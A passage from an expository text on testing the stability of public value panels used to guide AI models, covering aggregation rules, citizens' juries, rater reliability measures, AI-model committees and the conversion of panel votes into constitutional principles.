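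So a reward model can contradict a unanimous panel even when the data has no noise or bias. The theorem does not show how often this happens. Developers can check for it by counting the pairs on which the trained scores contradict a unanimous or majority preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a different way to fit the weights. On synthetic and real preference data, it produced fewer violations of both requirements than the standard method.

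### Choosing the rule that repeats best

If several rules are admissible and they disagree, a researcher might use the data to choose among them. Berker and colleagues propose a method called *Aggregation by Consistency*. It assigns each panelist to one of two groups by coin toss, applies every candidate rule to each group separately, and measures the Kendall tau distance between each rule's two rankings. It selects the rule with the smallest expected distance over all possible splits, which the researcher estimates in practice by averaging over a sample of random splits. The idea comes partly from peer review, where organisers have sent the same papers to two panels and treated disagreement between the panels as a sign of arbitrariness.

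Their worked example compares plurality, which counts first places, with veto, which counts last places. Of 30 people, ten rank the options X-Y-Z, ten X-Z-Y and ten Y-Z-X. Under plurality, X leads Y by 20 to 10 and Z has none, so both halves of a random split will nearly always produce the order X-Y-Z. Under veto, all three options tie with ten last places each. If one half contains six of the people who rank X last and four of those who rank Y last, the other half contains four and six, and the two halves put X and Y in opposite orders.

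Berker and colleagues prove that in any panel of this form with six or more members, the expected disagreement is at most 1.3125 under plurality and at least 1.5 under veto. With 30 members, the actual values are about 0.07 for plurality and 2.7 for veto, out of a maximum of 3. The method picks plurality, which makes sense because only the first places distinguish the options.

To test whether consistent rules are also accurate, the researchers simulated panels with a known true ranking. In each simulation, 100 voters each ranked 10 of 100 items. In one set of simulations, rankings with more pairs in the wrong order were less likely. In the other, voters built their rankings from the top, choosing each next item with a probability proportional to its quality. For each set, statisticians know which rule best recovers the truth, in the sense of finding the ranking that makes the observed votes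 most likely. That rule also had the smallest disagreement between halves, so Aggregation by Consistency would have selected it without any information about how the votes were generated.

They also tried the method on ratings, using the scores that 136 reviewers gave to proposals for telescope time. For each of 119 proposals with six to eight scores, they split the scores in half, summarised each half, and compared the two resulting rankings of all the proposals. The table gives the average distance between the two rankings over 1,000 splits, as a share of the maximum.

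| Way of combining scores | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.364 |
| Geometric mean | 0.369 |
| Median | 0.371 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest score | 0.371 |
| Maximum | 0.409 |
| Minimum | 0.444 |

Two unrelated rankings would score about 0.5, so with only three or four scores per half, none of these methods was very consistent. The median and the trimmed mean match because dropping the highest and lowest of three or four scores and averaging the rest gives the median.

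The third test used 25 American city elections from 2008 to 2012, with between 2,477 and 262,312 voters. All used instant runoff, which was the least consistent rule in some of them, including the 2009 election for Aspen's city council. In 21 of the 25, at least one rule gave the same full ranking in both halves of every split, though which rule did so varied. This sample overstates how often the choice of rule matters, because the researchers excluded ten elections in which every rule was perfectly consistent. They also excluded two Minneapolis elections with hundreds of candidates.

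### Whether the most consistent rule is the right one

Equal treatment of options and the penalty for ties keep Aggregation by Consistency from choosing a rule that ignores the panel altogether, but not from favouring rules that leave out information someone considers important. The expected disagreements on the panel of 21 illustrate this:

| Rule | A and B | A and C | B and C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
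| Plurality | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 2.20 |
| Borda | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 1.16 |
| Veto | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.83 |

Of these three rules, the method selects veto. Nobody ranks B last, so the two pairs that include B come out the same way in practically every split. But someone who thinks first choices should count for something has no reason to change their mind just because last-place counts are more consistent across splits.

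Plurality's total is worse than 1.5, the average for two random rankings. This is partly because the halves divide a fixed panel, so if one half has more than its share of A's supporters, the other has fewer. Under Borda, A and C tie on the full panel, so the halves must either rank them in opposite orders or both tie them. Two new panels from an evenly divided public would rank them in the same order about half the time. Nearly all of Borda's disagreement is about the order of A and C, which wouldn't matter to a developer who only needs the winner.

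In the simulations, consistency and accuracy went together when a true ranking generated the votes. Berker and colleagues support this link with an analogy from statistics, where the best unbiased estimate is the one that varies least from sample to sample. An unbiased estimate is right on average, so reducing its variation brings it closer to the truth. Their analogy replaces unbiasedness with equal treatment of people and options. But a rule can treat people and options equally without being right on average, and where there is no true ranking, there is no reason to expect a rule that varies less to give a better answer.

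For the telescope scores, taking the minimum gives the least repeatable results because it depends on a single reviewer, and probably also because it produces more ties. A developer running a value panel may want to use the minimum anyway, for example if panelists rate how each policy would affect them and she wants to protect whoever fares worst. The low consistency is a reason not to use the minimum, but it doesn't show that her aim is wrong. It would be better to keep the aim and use a more reliable measure, such as the average of the lowest tenth of ratings on a larger panel.

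Researchers have had a similar argument about clustering, the task of sorting data into groups when nobody knows how many groups there are. A popular approach picks the number that gives the most stable grouping across samples, and Berker and colleagues cite its success in support of their method. But in a 2006 paper, Shai Ben-David, Ulrike von Luxburg and Dávid Pál argued that stability is not well suited to choosing the number of groups. They showed that with large samples, a grouping is stable if the quantity the method minimises has a single best solution, and unstable if several solutions tie. Whether solutions tie can depend on symmetries in the data that are unrelated to the true number of groups.

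For example, suppose three equally large, tight clusters of points sit at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line. A method set to find two groups will merge the clusters at 0 and 1 every time because they are closest, so the result is stable even though the number of groups is wrong. If the third cluster sits at 2 instead, merging the left pair is exactly as good as merging the right pair, and the result flips between samples, so a stability check would reveal a problem only in this second case.

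Any ordinary aggregation rule becomes consistent once the panel is large enough, unless the population is tied under that rule. With 2,100 people in the same proportions as the panel of 21, plurality, instant runoff and Borda all repeat well, but each elects a different option. Consistency is most useful for small panels, where low consistency can indicate that a rule's output is mostly chance.

Letting the data choose the rule can also lower an option's position when some panelists move it up their rankings, because the method may switch to a different rule. Berker and colleagues prove that this can happen with any rule-choosing method that treats people equally and reverses its choice of positional rule when everyone's ranking is reversed. Such cases were usually rare in their experiments, but a developer would still find it hard to explain to panelists that an option lost because some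 of them ranked it higher.

### Changing the options

A verdict can also depend on which options the panelists saw. The simplest check is to remove each option in turn and recompute the result. On the panel of 21, A wins under plurality only if B and C are both present. Without B, C beats A by 11 to 10, and without C, B beats A by 13 to 8. B still wins under Borda and pairwise majority when either rival is removed.

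Borda has a different weakness, which is that adding similar options can change the winner. Suppose the developers also offer a second way of declining, such as a refusal with an apology, which every panelist ranks just below A. Borda now gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and B's lead over A shrinks from nine points to one. With a third refusal ranked just below the second, A wins by 60 to 53, even though B still beats every other option in pairwise contests. Each added refusal gains A one point on B for every panelist who ranks A above B.

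*Clones* are options that everyone ranks next to each other. They are a practical problem for reward models because a language model can easily produce ten polite refusals and one balanced answer to the same request. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes 2025 work showing that weighting comparisons suitably can make Bradley–Terry training robust to clones.

Participants in online consultations write hundreds of opinions, and somebody has to pick a few for others to consider. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared ways of doing this on American discussions about the right to protest, each with 105 to 307 participants. They counted a participant as unrepresented if she approved none of the selected opinions. On the two most divisive questions, picking the opinions with the most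 approvals represented people no better than picking at random, and sometimes worse. Popular opinions tend to resemble each other, so the same people approve of all of them.

Choosing opinions by their lowest approval rate in any political group did better, but it requires knowing participants' politics. Methods that guarantee an opinion to every large enough group with a shared view left the fewest people unrepresented when only two or three opinions could be shown. No method was best on every measure. Participants voted on only a few opinions each, so a model predicted most of the approvals in this dataset. But Hafid and colleagues found the same patterns in data from a British online assembly with complete votes.

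Language models can now draft the options that a group votes on. The *Habermas machine*, a system that helps groups find common ground, drafts 16 statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and keeps the winner. It does this four times, and the members then vote on the four winners. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues ask whether this many drafts is enough when the range of possible statements is practically infinite.

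Their standard, the *proportional veto core*, lets larger groups block more statements. A group that makes up a share *t* of the population can block a statement if all its members agree that more than a share 1 − *t* of possible drafts are better. For example, 30 per cent of people can block a statement if they agree that more than 70 per cent of drafts are better. To allow for a limited sample, the researchers raise this threshold by ε. They prove that, with probability 1 − δ, a sample of ln(1/δ)/ε drafts will include at least one that no group can block. For 16 drafts and 95 per cent probability, ε is about 0.19, so the 30 per cent group would have to prefer about 89 per cent of drafts for the guarantee to protect it.

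Recognising an unblockable statement takes more drafts than producing one, and the number grows in proportion to 1/ε². The researchers' method repeatedly picks a person at random and removes her least favourite of the remaining drafts until one is left. To guarantee a 95 per cent chance of success at ε = 0.1, their formula requires almost 10,800 drafts, regardless of the population's size. This covers the worst case, and far fewer were enough in their simulations. They had a language model play 100 people with different backgrounds, and ran each selection rule on 20 people and 20 drafts. A rule designed to respect the veto right almost always chose a statement that no group among the 100 could block, even at ε = 0. Borda came next, followed by the Habermas machine's voting rule, instant runoff and plurality. Plurality did worse than a random choice on all six topics.

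The ranking of rules partly reflects the standard used to judge them, which rewards protection for minorities. The top-ranked rule was built to meet that standard. The standard also depends on what the model tends to write. Suppose a model drafts statements in favour of A, B and C equally often, and the panel of 21 votes on them. The 11 people who rank A last prefer two thirds of the drafts to it, more than the 48 per cent they need to block it. The ten who rank C last can block C in the same way, leaving only B. If 70 per cent of the drafts instead favour A and the rest divide equally between B and C, A's eight supporters prefer 70 per cent of the drafts to B. This exceeds the 62 per cent they need to block B, and only A is left.

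Chooi and colleagues accept this dependence and say the mix of drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters. The dependence lets a minority block a rare insulting statement that a slight majority prefers, which a rule immune to clones would not allow. But it also lets whoever writes the model's prompt influence the verdict. Developers can measure that influence by drafting several sets of statements with different prompts and models, asking the same panelists to choose from each set, and checking whether the winning statements lead to the same decisions on concrete requests.

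## Repeating the exercise with an independent panel

Removing panelists, resampling them and changing the aggregation rule all reuse one panel's judgments. If A's supporters ignored the invitation, or a facilitator steered the discussion towards B, every version of the profile contains the same distortion. Convening an independent panel repeats the recruitment, discussion and voting with new people, so it can reveal problems with the first panel's membership and with how it reached its judgments.

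Two panels can also disagree by chance. Suppose a second panel of 21 has one fewer A-B-C panelist than the first and one more C-B-A panelist. Plurality elects C by 8 first choices to 7, whereas it elected A on the first panel. Instant runoff still elects C, and Borda and pairwise majority still elect B. The change in the plurality winner is little reason to suspect the recruitment or the discussion, because A won under plurality in only 45 per cent of the panels resampled from the first one. A win for A under Borda would be more surprising, since that happened in only 4 per cent of resamples.

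Even these percentages can understate how often two panels will differ by chance, because both panels vary around the public's actual split. If two panels of 18 people come from an evenly divided public, the numbers in favour will differ by six or more (at least 33 percentage points) about one time in 15.

### What to keep the same and what to change

A researcher who wants to explain a difference between panels has to limit what she changes.

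| What changes | What stays the same | What could explain a difference too large for chance |
|---|---|---|
| The group, after randomly dividing one large sample | Recruitment, programme, witnesses, facilitators | Discussions that developed differently |
| The people, after recruiting again in the same area | Programme, witnesses, facilitators | The discussions, or who agreed to take part |
| The people and the place | Programme, witnesses, facilitators | Any of the above, or local opinion |
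| The facilitators | Source of panelists, programme, witnesses | The discussions or how the facilitators led them |
| The witnesses and briefing material | Source of panelists, question, facilitators | The discussions, or the evidence and its framing |
| Everything except the question and the population | Question, population | Any part of the process |

The last design is the hardest test to pass, so agreement under it is the most informative. But if the panels disagree, the researcher won't know why. She may therefore want to start with this design and use the narrower ones only if the panels disagree.

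An evaluator who runs only one panel per facilitator can't separate the facilitator's influence from the course that one discussion happened to take. She needs at least two panels per facilitator to compare how much results differ between facilitators with how much they differ between panels led by the same one.

Some researchers deliberately recruit panels with different levels of experience. *Citizens' Juries*, a study of older people's views on smart homes in Nottingham, describes one jury of newcomers and another to which the organisers invited people who had attended earlier sessions on the topic. A difference between the juries could reflect what the second group had learned, the kind of person who returns for another session, or both. Randomly assigning people to the earlier sessions would have separated these two effects.

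### Two juries on explaining AI decisions

In early 2019, two British citizens' juries considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes them less accurate. A *citizens' jury* is a smaller kind of citizens' assembly whose members hear witnesses before they vote. One jury met in Manchester and the other in Coventry. Each had 18 jurors, and nobody served on both. According to *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021), the organisers kept the process identical, in that both juries lasted five days, heard the same presentations and had the same two facilitators.

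The jurors chose between three invented systems for each of four uses. System A was 75 per cent accurate and explained its decisions fully, B was 85 per cent accurate and explained them partly, and C was 95 per cent accurate and gave no explanation. These are the combined votes:

| Use | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
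| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Van der Veer and colleagues report that the two juries voted comparably on everything except job applicants. The totals alone show that the medical verdicts held in both cities. Even if all the dissenters had been on one jury, at least 13 of its 18 members would have chosen C for strokes and at least 15 for kidneys. The verdict on offenders is less certain, because juries that voted 8-6-4 and 7-7-4 would look comparable, but one would have a winner and the other a tie.

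On job applicants, Manchester's jurors split equally among the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose system B. Subtracting Manchester's votes from the totals gives the rest of the table.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Coventry | 1 | 14 | 3 |

A *chi-squared test* measures how far such counts are from what we would expect if both juries had the same underlying preferences. Here we would expect 3.5 votes for A, 10 for B and 4.5 for C in each city. For each of the six cells, we square the difference between the actual and expected count, then divide by the expected count. Adding up the results gives about 7.8. If jurors vote independently, a total this high arises by chance about 2 per cent of the time (p ≈ 0.02).

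The p-value of 0.02 overstates the evidence for a real difference between the juries. Four of the six expected counts are below 5, which can make the approximation unreliable. An exact calculation also gives 0.02, so the approximation is accurate here, but there are so few jurors that if one Coventry juror had chosen A instead of B, p would be about 0.06.

The job-applicant vote also stands out only because it showed the largest difference between juries among the four votes compared. Even if the juries did not really differ, the chance that at least one of four independent comparisons would produce a p-value of 0.02 or less is about 8 per cent. Some of these comparisons could hardly have revealed a difference. Only three jurors rejected C for kidneys, and even if all three had been on the same jury, a split that uneven would occur by chance 23 per cent of the time.

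The most serious problem is that the jurors had spent days talking to each other. They voted anonymously, but they had first discussed each system's advantages in small groups. If the votes of two people on the same jury had a correlation of just 0.1, each jury's effective sample size would shrink by a factor of 2.7, from 18 to about 7. Dividing the chi-squared total by the same factor reduces it to 2.9 and raises p to about 0.24.

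Whether the juries disagreed depends on how their votes are summarized. Manchester had no winner, while Coventry had a clear one. But the systems can be ordered from most explainable to most accurate, and the median juror in both cities chose B. A developer who had decided in advance to follow the median would therefore have chosen B both times.

The juries weren't entirely independent, either. The Jefferson Center, the American organisation that supplied the facilitators, lists the two juries in consecutive weeks. The facilitators had watched the first jury deliberate before the second began, and could have steered the second without meaning to. Running the panels at the same time with different facilitators prevents this, but then any difference between the results may come from the facilitators. Organisers could also keep the first panel's votes from the facilitators until the second has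 finished, although the facilitators will still remember the discussion.

### Juries on sharing health data

Two earlier juries came closer to differing only in their members. Tully, Bozentko and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records*, recruited both juries from Greater Manchester and gave them the same question, programme and witnesses. They also matched the juries on an initial question about privacy. At the start, nine of the 17 people who completed the first jury leaned towards sharing data, as did ten of the 17 on the second.

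Of the 34 jurors on the two juries, 33 voted to let a public health body create records for research and similar purposes, and most wanted patients to be able to opt out. The first jury supported sharing more strongly, while the second was more cautious and wanted to give patients more control, even though both had started with similar views on privacy. A developer could treat this as a success if they needed only a yes or no, but not if they needed detailed rules on access.

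In 2021, three online juries considered how Britain had shared health data during the pandemic. They had the same design, facilitators and witnesses but different participants, and 53 people completed them in total. *Citizens’ Juries on Health Data Sharing in a Pandemic*, by NIHR ARC-GM, a health research organisation in Greater Manchester, reports the juries' combined results. Of the jurors, 87 per cent wanted OpenSAFELY, a system for analysing health records, to continue for as long as it was valuable, and 58 per cent wanted the same for the national COVID-19 data store.

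If all 53 voted, the 87 per cent figure means that only seven people did not support OpenSAFELY, so a majority of every jury did. The 58 per cent figure amounts to 31 votes, which could be 17 of 17 on one jury and only 7 of 18 on each of the others, so it does not establish a majority on every jury. Organisers who repeat an exercise should therefore publish each panel's votes next to the total, because readers cannot compare the panels from the total alone.

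### Different places, different recommendations

Two Canadian provinces asked citizens' assemblies to recommend a voting system, and the assemblies chose different ones. In 2004, British Columbia's 160 members voted 146 to 7 to recommend the single transferable vote, in which people rank candidates and each district elects several of them. In 2007, Ontario's 103 members voted 94 to 8 for a mixed-member system, in which people vote for both a local representative and a party.

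Removing a few members or resampling either assembly would almost never have overturned its final vote. The comparison doesn't support the conclusion that citizens' assemblies are unreliable even when their majorities are large, because the provinces have different geographies and party histories, and a system that suits one may not suit the other. The assemblies also had different staff and heard different evidence. Ontario's members could also know that British Columbia's proposal had narrowly missed the 60 per cent it needed in a 2005 referendum.

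Because each province held only one assembly, we can't tell whether these explanations account for the difference or whether the discussions just happened to go differently. A second assembly in each province would have helped. If both assemblies in British Columbia had chosen one system and both in Ontario had chosen the other, the difference would probably have reflected the provinces or how they organised the process. If assemblies in the same province had disagreed, neither recommendation would have been a reliable guide to what that province's informed public wanted.

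### Many decisions by two committees

Asking two panels one question gives a single comparison, and they could agree by luck. If both chose at random among three options, they would agree a third of the time. A researcher learns more by asking them many questions.

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees independently review 166 submitted papers. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26 per cent. Since each accepted just under a quarter of the papers, the second rejected more than half of those that the first accepted. If the committees had chosen the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35 per cent. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on about 23 per cent.

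A developer could run the same test on a value target by putting 150 requests to two panels and counting how often their verdicts differ. She should compare that count with the count expected by chance. If each panel declines 90 per cent of requests, the two will agree on 82 per cent even if they choose which requests to decline at random.

### How closely averages repeat

When panelists give numerical ratings, a researcher can estimate how well a second panel's averages would match the first's from how much the individuals agree. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, define *k-rater reliability* as the agreement between repeated sets of aggregate ratings, each based on *k* people, after allowing for chance. If *r* is the reliability of one person's ratings, the reliability of an average of *k* people's ratings is

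kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula follows if each rating is the sum of a value that everyone shares for the item and a personal deviation. The shared values vary between items with variance *V*, and the deviations have variance *E*. The reliability of one rating, *r*, is the fraction of its variance that comes from the shared values, V / (V + E). Averaging over *k* people leaves *V* unchanged but reduces *E* to E/k, so the reliability of the average is V / (V + E/k), which can be rearranged into the formula. Here *r* measures how much people agree about which items deserve higher ratings, whereas in the effective sample size it measures how much members of one discussion group influence each other.

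With *r* = 0.2, individuals barely agree, but the formula gives a reliability of 0.56 for five raters and 0.96 for 100. Two panels of 100 could therefore produce nearly identical average ratings even though two people picked at random would often disagree. Such averages describe the group reliably but poorly predict what any one member wants. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting the reliability of individual and aggregate ratings together.

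They tested the formula on WordSim-353, a dataset in which people rate how similar two words are. They twice collected 13 new ratings for each of the 353 pairs. The reliability was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13. Bootstrapping only one of the new datasets gave 0.943, within 0.003 of the result from a real repeat. However, both sets of raters came from the same online marketplace and followed the same instructions.

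The formula applies to averages of numerical ratings. It doesn't apply to instant runoff or written principles, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes on yes-or-no questions.

Even when reliability is high, two panels can easily rank similarly rated requests in a different order. At a reliability of 0.96, their averages for the same request typically differ by more than a quarter of the spread between requests. Reliability also depends on which requests the researcher includes. If she keeps only contentious requests, whose shared values are half as far apart, the reliability for 100 raters falls from 0.96 to 0.86. Adding easy requests would raise it without making the verdicts on difficult ones any more stable.

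### Agreement within and between groups

The formula assumes that the second panel's members are interchangeable with the first's. To test this, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, compare each person with people in the other panel. Their measure, *cross-kappa*, is

1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is the average disagreement between all pairs of people from different panels who judged the same item. The expected disagreement uses the same people but pairs their judgments regardless of item. Low agreement within the panels also lowers cross-kappa, so the researchers divide it by the square root of the product of the two panels' internal reliabilities to get the *normalised* cross-kappa.

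Suppose two large panels judge two requests, and in each panel 80 per cent want to decline the first and 20 per cent the second. Two people from different panels disagree about a given request 32 per cent of the time. If their answers are paired regardless of request, they differ 50 per cent of the time. Cross-kappa is therefore 1 − 0.32/0.50 = 0.36, which looks poor even though the panels produced identical results. The reliability within each panel is also 0.36, so the normalised figure is 1.

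Wong and colleagues applied these measures to about four million judgments of facial expressions in videos. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur judged the same videos using the same platform and form. The results differed greatly between emotions:

| Emotion | Cities | Reliability within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
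| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.45, 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

For contentment, people in Kuala Lumpur agreed among themselves more than people in Mexico City did, but the two groups didn't agree with each other at all. By the k-rater formula, the average of ten people's ratings would have a reliability of about 0.89 in Mexico City and 0.95 in Kuala Lumpur. A researcher who worked in only one city would conclude that her results were highly repeatable. Wong and colleagues point out that resampling her raters would not correct this.

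The normalised figure approximates how closely the two groups' averages would match if individual noise were removed. Awe's low cross-kappa of 0.08 is therefore mostly due to disagreement within each city, which a larger panel would average out. The lack of agreement on contentment would remain however many people took part. These figures can't show whether people in the two cities saw different emotions or understood the word differently. A researcher running a value panel would have to ask people what they meant before concluding that two populations hold different values.

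### Bias that both panels share

Agreement between panels is weaker evidence when the same thing influenced both. Suppose 45 per cent of the public would prefer C to A after a balanced briefing, but the organisers' briefing raises this to 60 per cent. Two panels of 1,000 given the organisers' briefing would almost always both report a majority for C. The briefing would cause this agreement even if the panels had no members in common and no contact with each other.

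More panels don't solve this. If the shared bias has a typical size of *b* and each panel varies around it by *p*, the average of *n* panels typically differs from the unbiased result by

√(b² + p²/n)

If panels share a bias of 10 percentage points and the panel variation is 12 points, roughly that of a jury of 18, one panel is typically off by about 16 points and the average of four panels by about 12. Adding more panels cannot bring the typical error below 10 points. Differences between panels can be used to estimate only the panel variation, *p*, not the shared bias.

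The AI juries had several possible sources of shared bias. *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019), by the ICO, the British data protection regulator that co-commissioned the juries, acknowledges that some people consider the trade-off between accuracy and explanation a false dichotomy. It also says that the organisers arguably overemphasised how accurate some systems were and left out information about their robustness, to simplify the choice and gauge opinion on accurate but opaque systems. The large majorities in each jury that chose the most accurate system in medicine therefore did so under a framing that may have favoured it.

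The contrast between medical and other uses has a similar weakness. Jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity for the medical scenarios, but from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts for the others. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected how jurors made the trade-off. A second jury with the same witnesses couldn't correct the problem, so a better repeat would include a rejected job applicant and a doctor who uses the medical system.

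Shared recruitment can have the same effect. The organisers found 32 of the 36 AI jurors through a job website. People looking for work may have unusual views on automated job screening, even if the juries they sit on match the census.

Sound evidence can also move people in the same direction. In the health-data study, 17 jurors became more willing to share data and two moved towards more patient control. The researchers think jurors became less sceptical as they learned about the benefits and risks. That may be right, but persuasive witnesses could also have produced the same pattern in both juries, and the votes don't show which explanation is correct.

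To test for shared framing, a researcher can ask two teams with opposing views to prepare separate briefing packs, and randomly assign two panels to each pack. Suppose 62 and 58 per cent favour C on the panels with the first pack, and 41 and 45 per cent on those with the second. Panels with the same pack differ by only 4 points, but the packs' averages differ by 17. If each panel has a few hundred people, chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the verdict depends on the briefing. With a single pack, she would have seen only close agreement. If all four panels had come out near 60 per cent, she could conclude that the differences between the packs did not produce the result, but an assumption that both teams made still might have.

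### Repeating panels of AI models

Developers can also ask several AI models to discuss a question and vote, which makes the exercise easy to repeat. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) studied committees of five models that argued for 20 rounds about policy on subjects such as immigration, health and free speech. Each of the 12 scenarios offered three options.

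In one experiment, the researchers ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with all randomness removed. Exact repeats produced identical text. The researchers then reworded or reformatted each scenario in 19 ways that kept its facts and options, and these changes often altered the final decision. The committee had therefore passed the simplest repeat test, but this was no evidence that its verdict followed from the substance of the case.

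The discussion was part of the reason the decision was sensitive to wording, because small differences in the models' first answers carried into the next round of argument. When the models gave their judgments once, without seeing each other's arguments, the decision was often less sensitive to wording, though not in every scenario.

The researchers also repeated runs of committees of commercial models at *temperature 0*, a setting that many users expect to give nearly the same answer every time, but identical runs still drifted apart. In one health scenario with five copies of GPT-4.1-mini, the average distance between the runs' preferences grew by about 2 per cent per round. Giving each copy a different role, such as defending rights or security, raised this to nearly 6 per cent. A committee of different models without roles drifted apart by about 10 per cent per round, but adding roles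 reduced this to about 5 per cent, so more diversity did not always make a committee less stable.

Showing the models 3 past arguments instead of 15 slowed the drift in all four scenarios where the researchers tried it. They didn't test whether the steadier committees made better decisions, and larger or newer models may behave differently.

Running the same models again is closer to asking the same people twice than to recruiting an independent panel. Every copy of a model has the same training, so any bias from that training will appear in both runs. Changing the models makes the runs more independent, although different companies' models may have learned from much of the same text. A developer who uses a committee of models should run it with several wordings and different sets of models, and report how often each option wins. She still has to ask a panel of people to find out whether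 the public would reach the same verdict.

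## Checking whether a stable judgment yields a stable AI model

Users see only the assistant's behavior, not the panel's aggregate judgment. Someone has to put that judgment into words or data, use it to train or instruct a model, and rely on the model to apply it to requests that no panelist considered. Each step can add variation, so a judgment that remains stable under removals, resampling and a check with an independent panel can still produce assistants that behave differently.

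The assistant's behaviour can change even if the winning option doesn't. Suppose developers train a reward model on the panel of 21, and two panelists move B from second place to last, one changing A-B-C to A-C-B and the other changing C-B-A to C-A-B. B still wins the Borda count, with 25 points to 19 for each of the others. But in the idealised training described earlier, with β = 5, the chance that the assistant chooses B falls from about 90 per cent to 77 per cent.

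### From votes to written principles

Huang and colleagues documented in detail how they turned votes into principles in the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, though it dates from 2023 and used models now long out of date. They started with 21 example statements, seven based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything this kind of training couldn't implement, such as a duty to report illegal activity.

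Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they voted. Each statement received a score, called its *group-aware consensus*, which was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the estimated share of the other. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other scores 0.72. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution, because they thought training was more likely to work with a document of similar length. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so the statement in the example would have been narrowly excluded.

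A second panel would probably have selected a somewhat different set. The participants cast 38,252 votes, or at most about 139 per remaining statement on average. If half of a statement's votes came from each group and 85 per cent of each group agreed, sampling error alone would give its score a standard error of about 0.05. The median score was 0.70, so the cut-off fell near the middle of the list, where small changes in scores can move statements into or out of the set. The paper's main text reports no second panel and no resampling of the votes, and leaves sensitivity analyses to future work.

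*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that the majority group prevailed on several divisive statements in this vote. Multiplying the groups' shares of support makes it harder for such statements to enter the constitution, since a score of 0.723 requires at least 72.3 per cent support in each group. But it also excludes principles on questions that divide the groups. If one group wants an assistant to refuse requests for persuasive political text and the other wants it to comply, neither principle passes, and the model has to handle these requests without guidance from the panel.

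The researchers also merged similar statements and reworded them to fit the training method. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The original could mean that the AI should meet a minimum standard, while the training version always favours the more respectful answer, even if both are respectful enough. Three people merged the statements independently and settled differences by consensus. This reduces the influence of any one person's judgment, but doesn't show how much another team's constitution would have differed.

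Different models can also derive different principles from identical judgments. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) introduced a method in which a language model reads pairs of answers and people's choices between them, proposes principles that might explain the choices, and keeps those that best help to reproduce them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) applied this method with two models to the same human choices from PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations with chatbots. One model's principles emphasised relationships and understanding the user's concerns, while the other's emphasised practical advice and inviting the user to say more. The two sets of principles reproduced new choices almost equally well (65.7 and 66.0 per cent), so accuracy gave no reason to regard either set as the raters' real principles.

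In its 2025 work on the Model Spec, OpenAI tried two ways of turning rankings into proposed amendments. In one, a researcher read the participants' answers and drafted changes. In the other, a reasoning model identified disagreements between the participants and the Spec, drafted changes, and kept those that brought judgments based on the Spec closer to the participants' rankings. Two versions of the automated process, one given large batches of conversations and the other given one conversation at a time, produced largely overlapping proposals. This is some evidence that the drafting step was stable, although both versions relied on the same model's interpretation of the Spec. The researcher noticed a concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent that the automated process missed.

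Internal reviewers then considered risks that the survey hadn't asked about, including large-scale, targeted political persuasion. The Spec might therefore have stayed the same even if a panel had consistently agreed that the assistant should write campaign texts.

### From written principles to answers

A list of principles is incomplete without a method for applying it. Suppose a constitution requires the assistant to be helpful, to be balanced and not to help anyone manipulate voters. If a user asks for a one-sided campaign text, the first principle favours writing it, and the other two favour presenting several sides. An assistant that follows the majority of principles will present several sides, but one that puts helpfulness first will write the text.

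Clifford and colleagues measured how much this choice matters, using three datasets of human preferences and six language models. For each pair of answers, a model recorded which answer each principle favoured, or that the principle didn't apply. In the simplest method, *majority vote*, the answer favoured by more principles won. The researchers compared this with a model judge that read the whole constitution and picked an answer directly. They also compared how different models applied single principles.

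| Comparison | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Final choices of the model judge and of majority vote, same constitution | 73.4% agreement | 78.4% agreement |
| Two different models applying the same principle | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| One model applying the same principle twice | 80.5% | – |

The first row covers complete verdicts. The other two cover single principles and include only cases where the principle applied in both readings. With two possible answers, random answers would agree half the time, so 73 per cent is a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

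The researchers refined the principles by discarding weak ones and having a model rewrite others based on where they had failed. Under one refined principle, a response should include concrete details unless the user wants a brief answer. After refinement, the model judge agreed more with the majority vote, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the before and after figures each have a margin of error of about four points. Agreement between different models barely changed.

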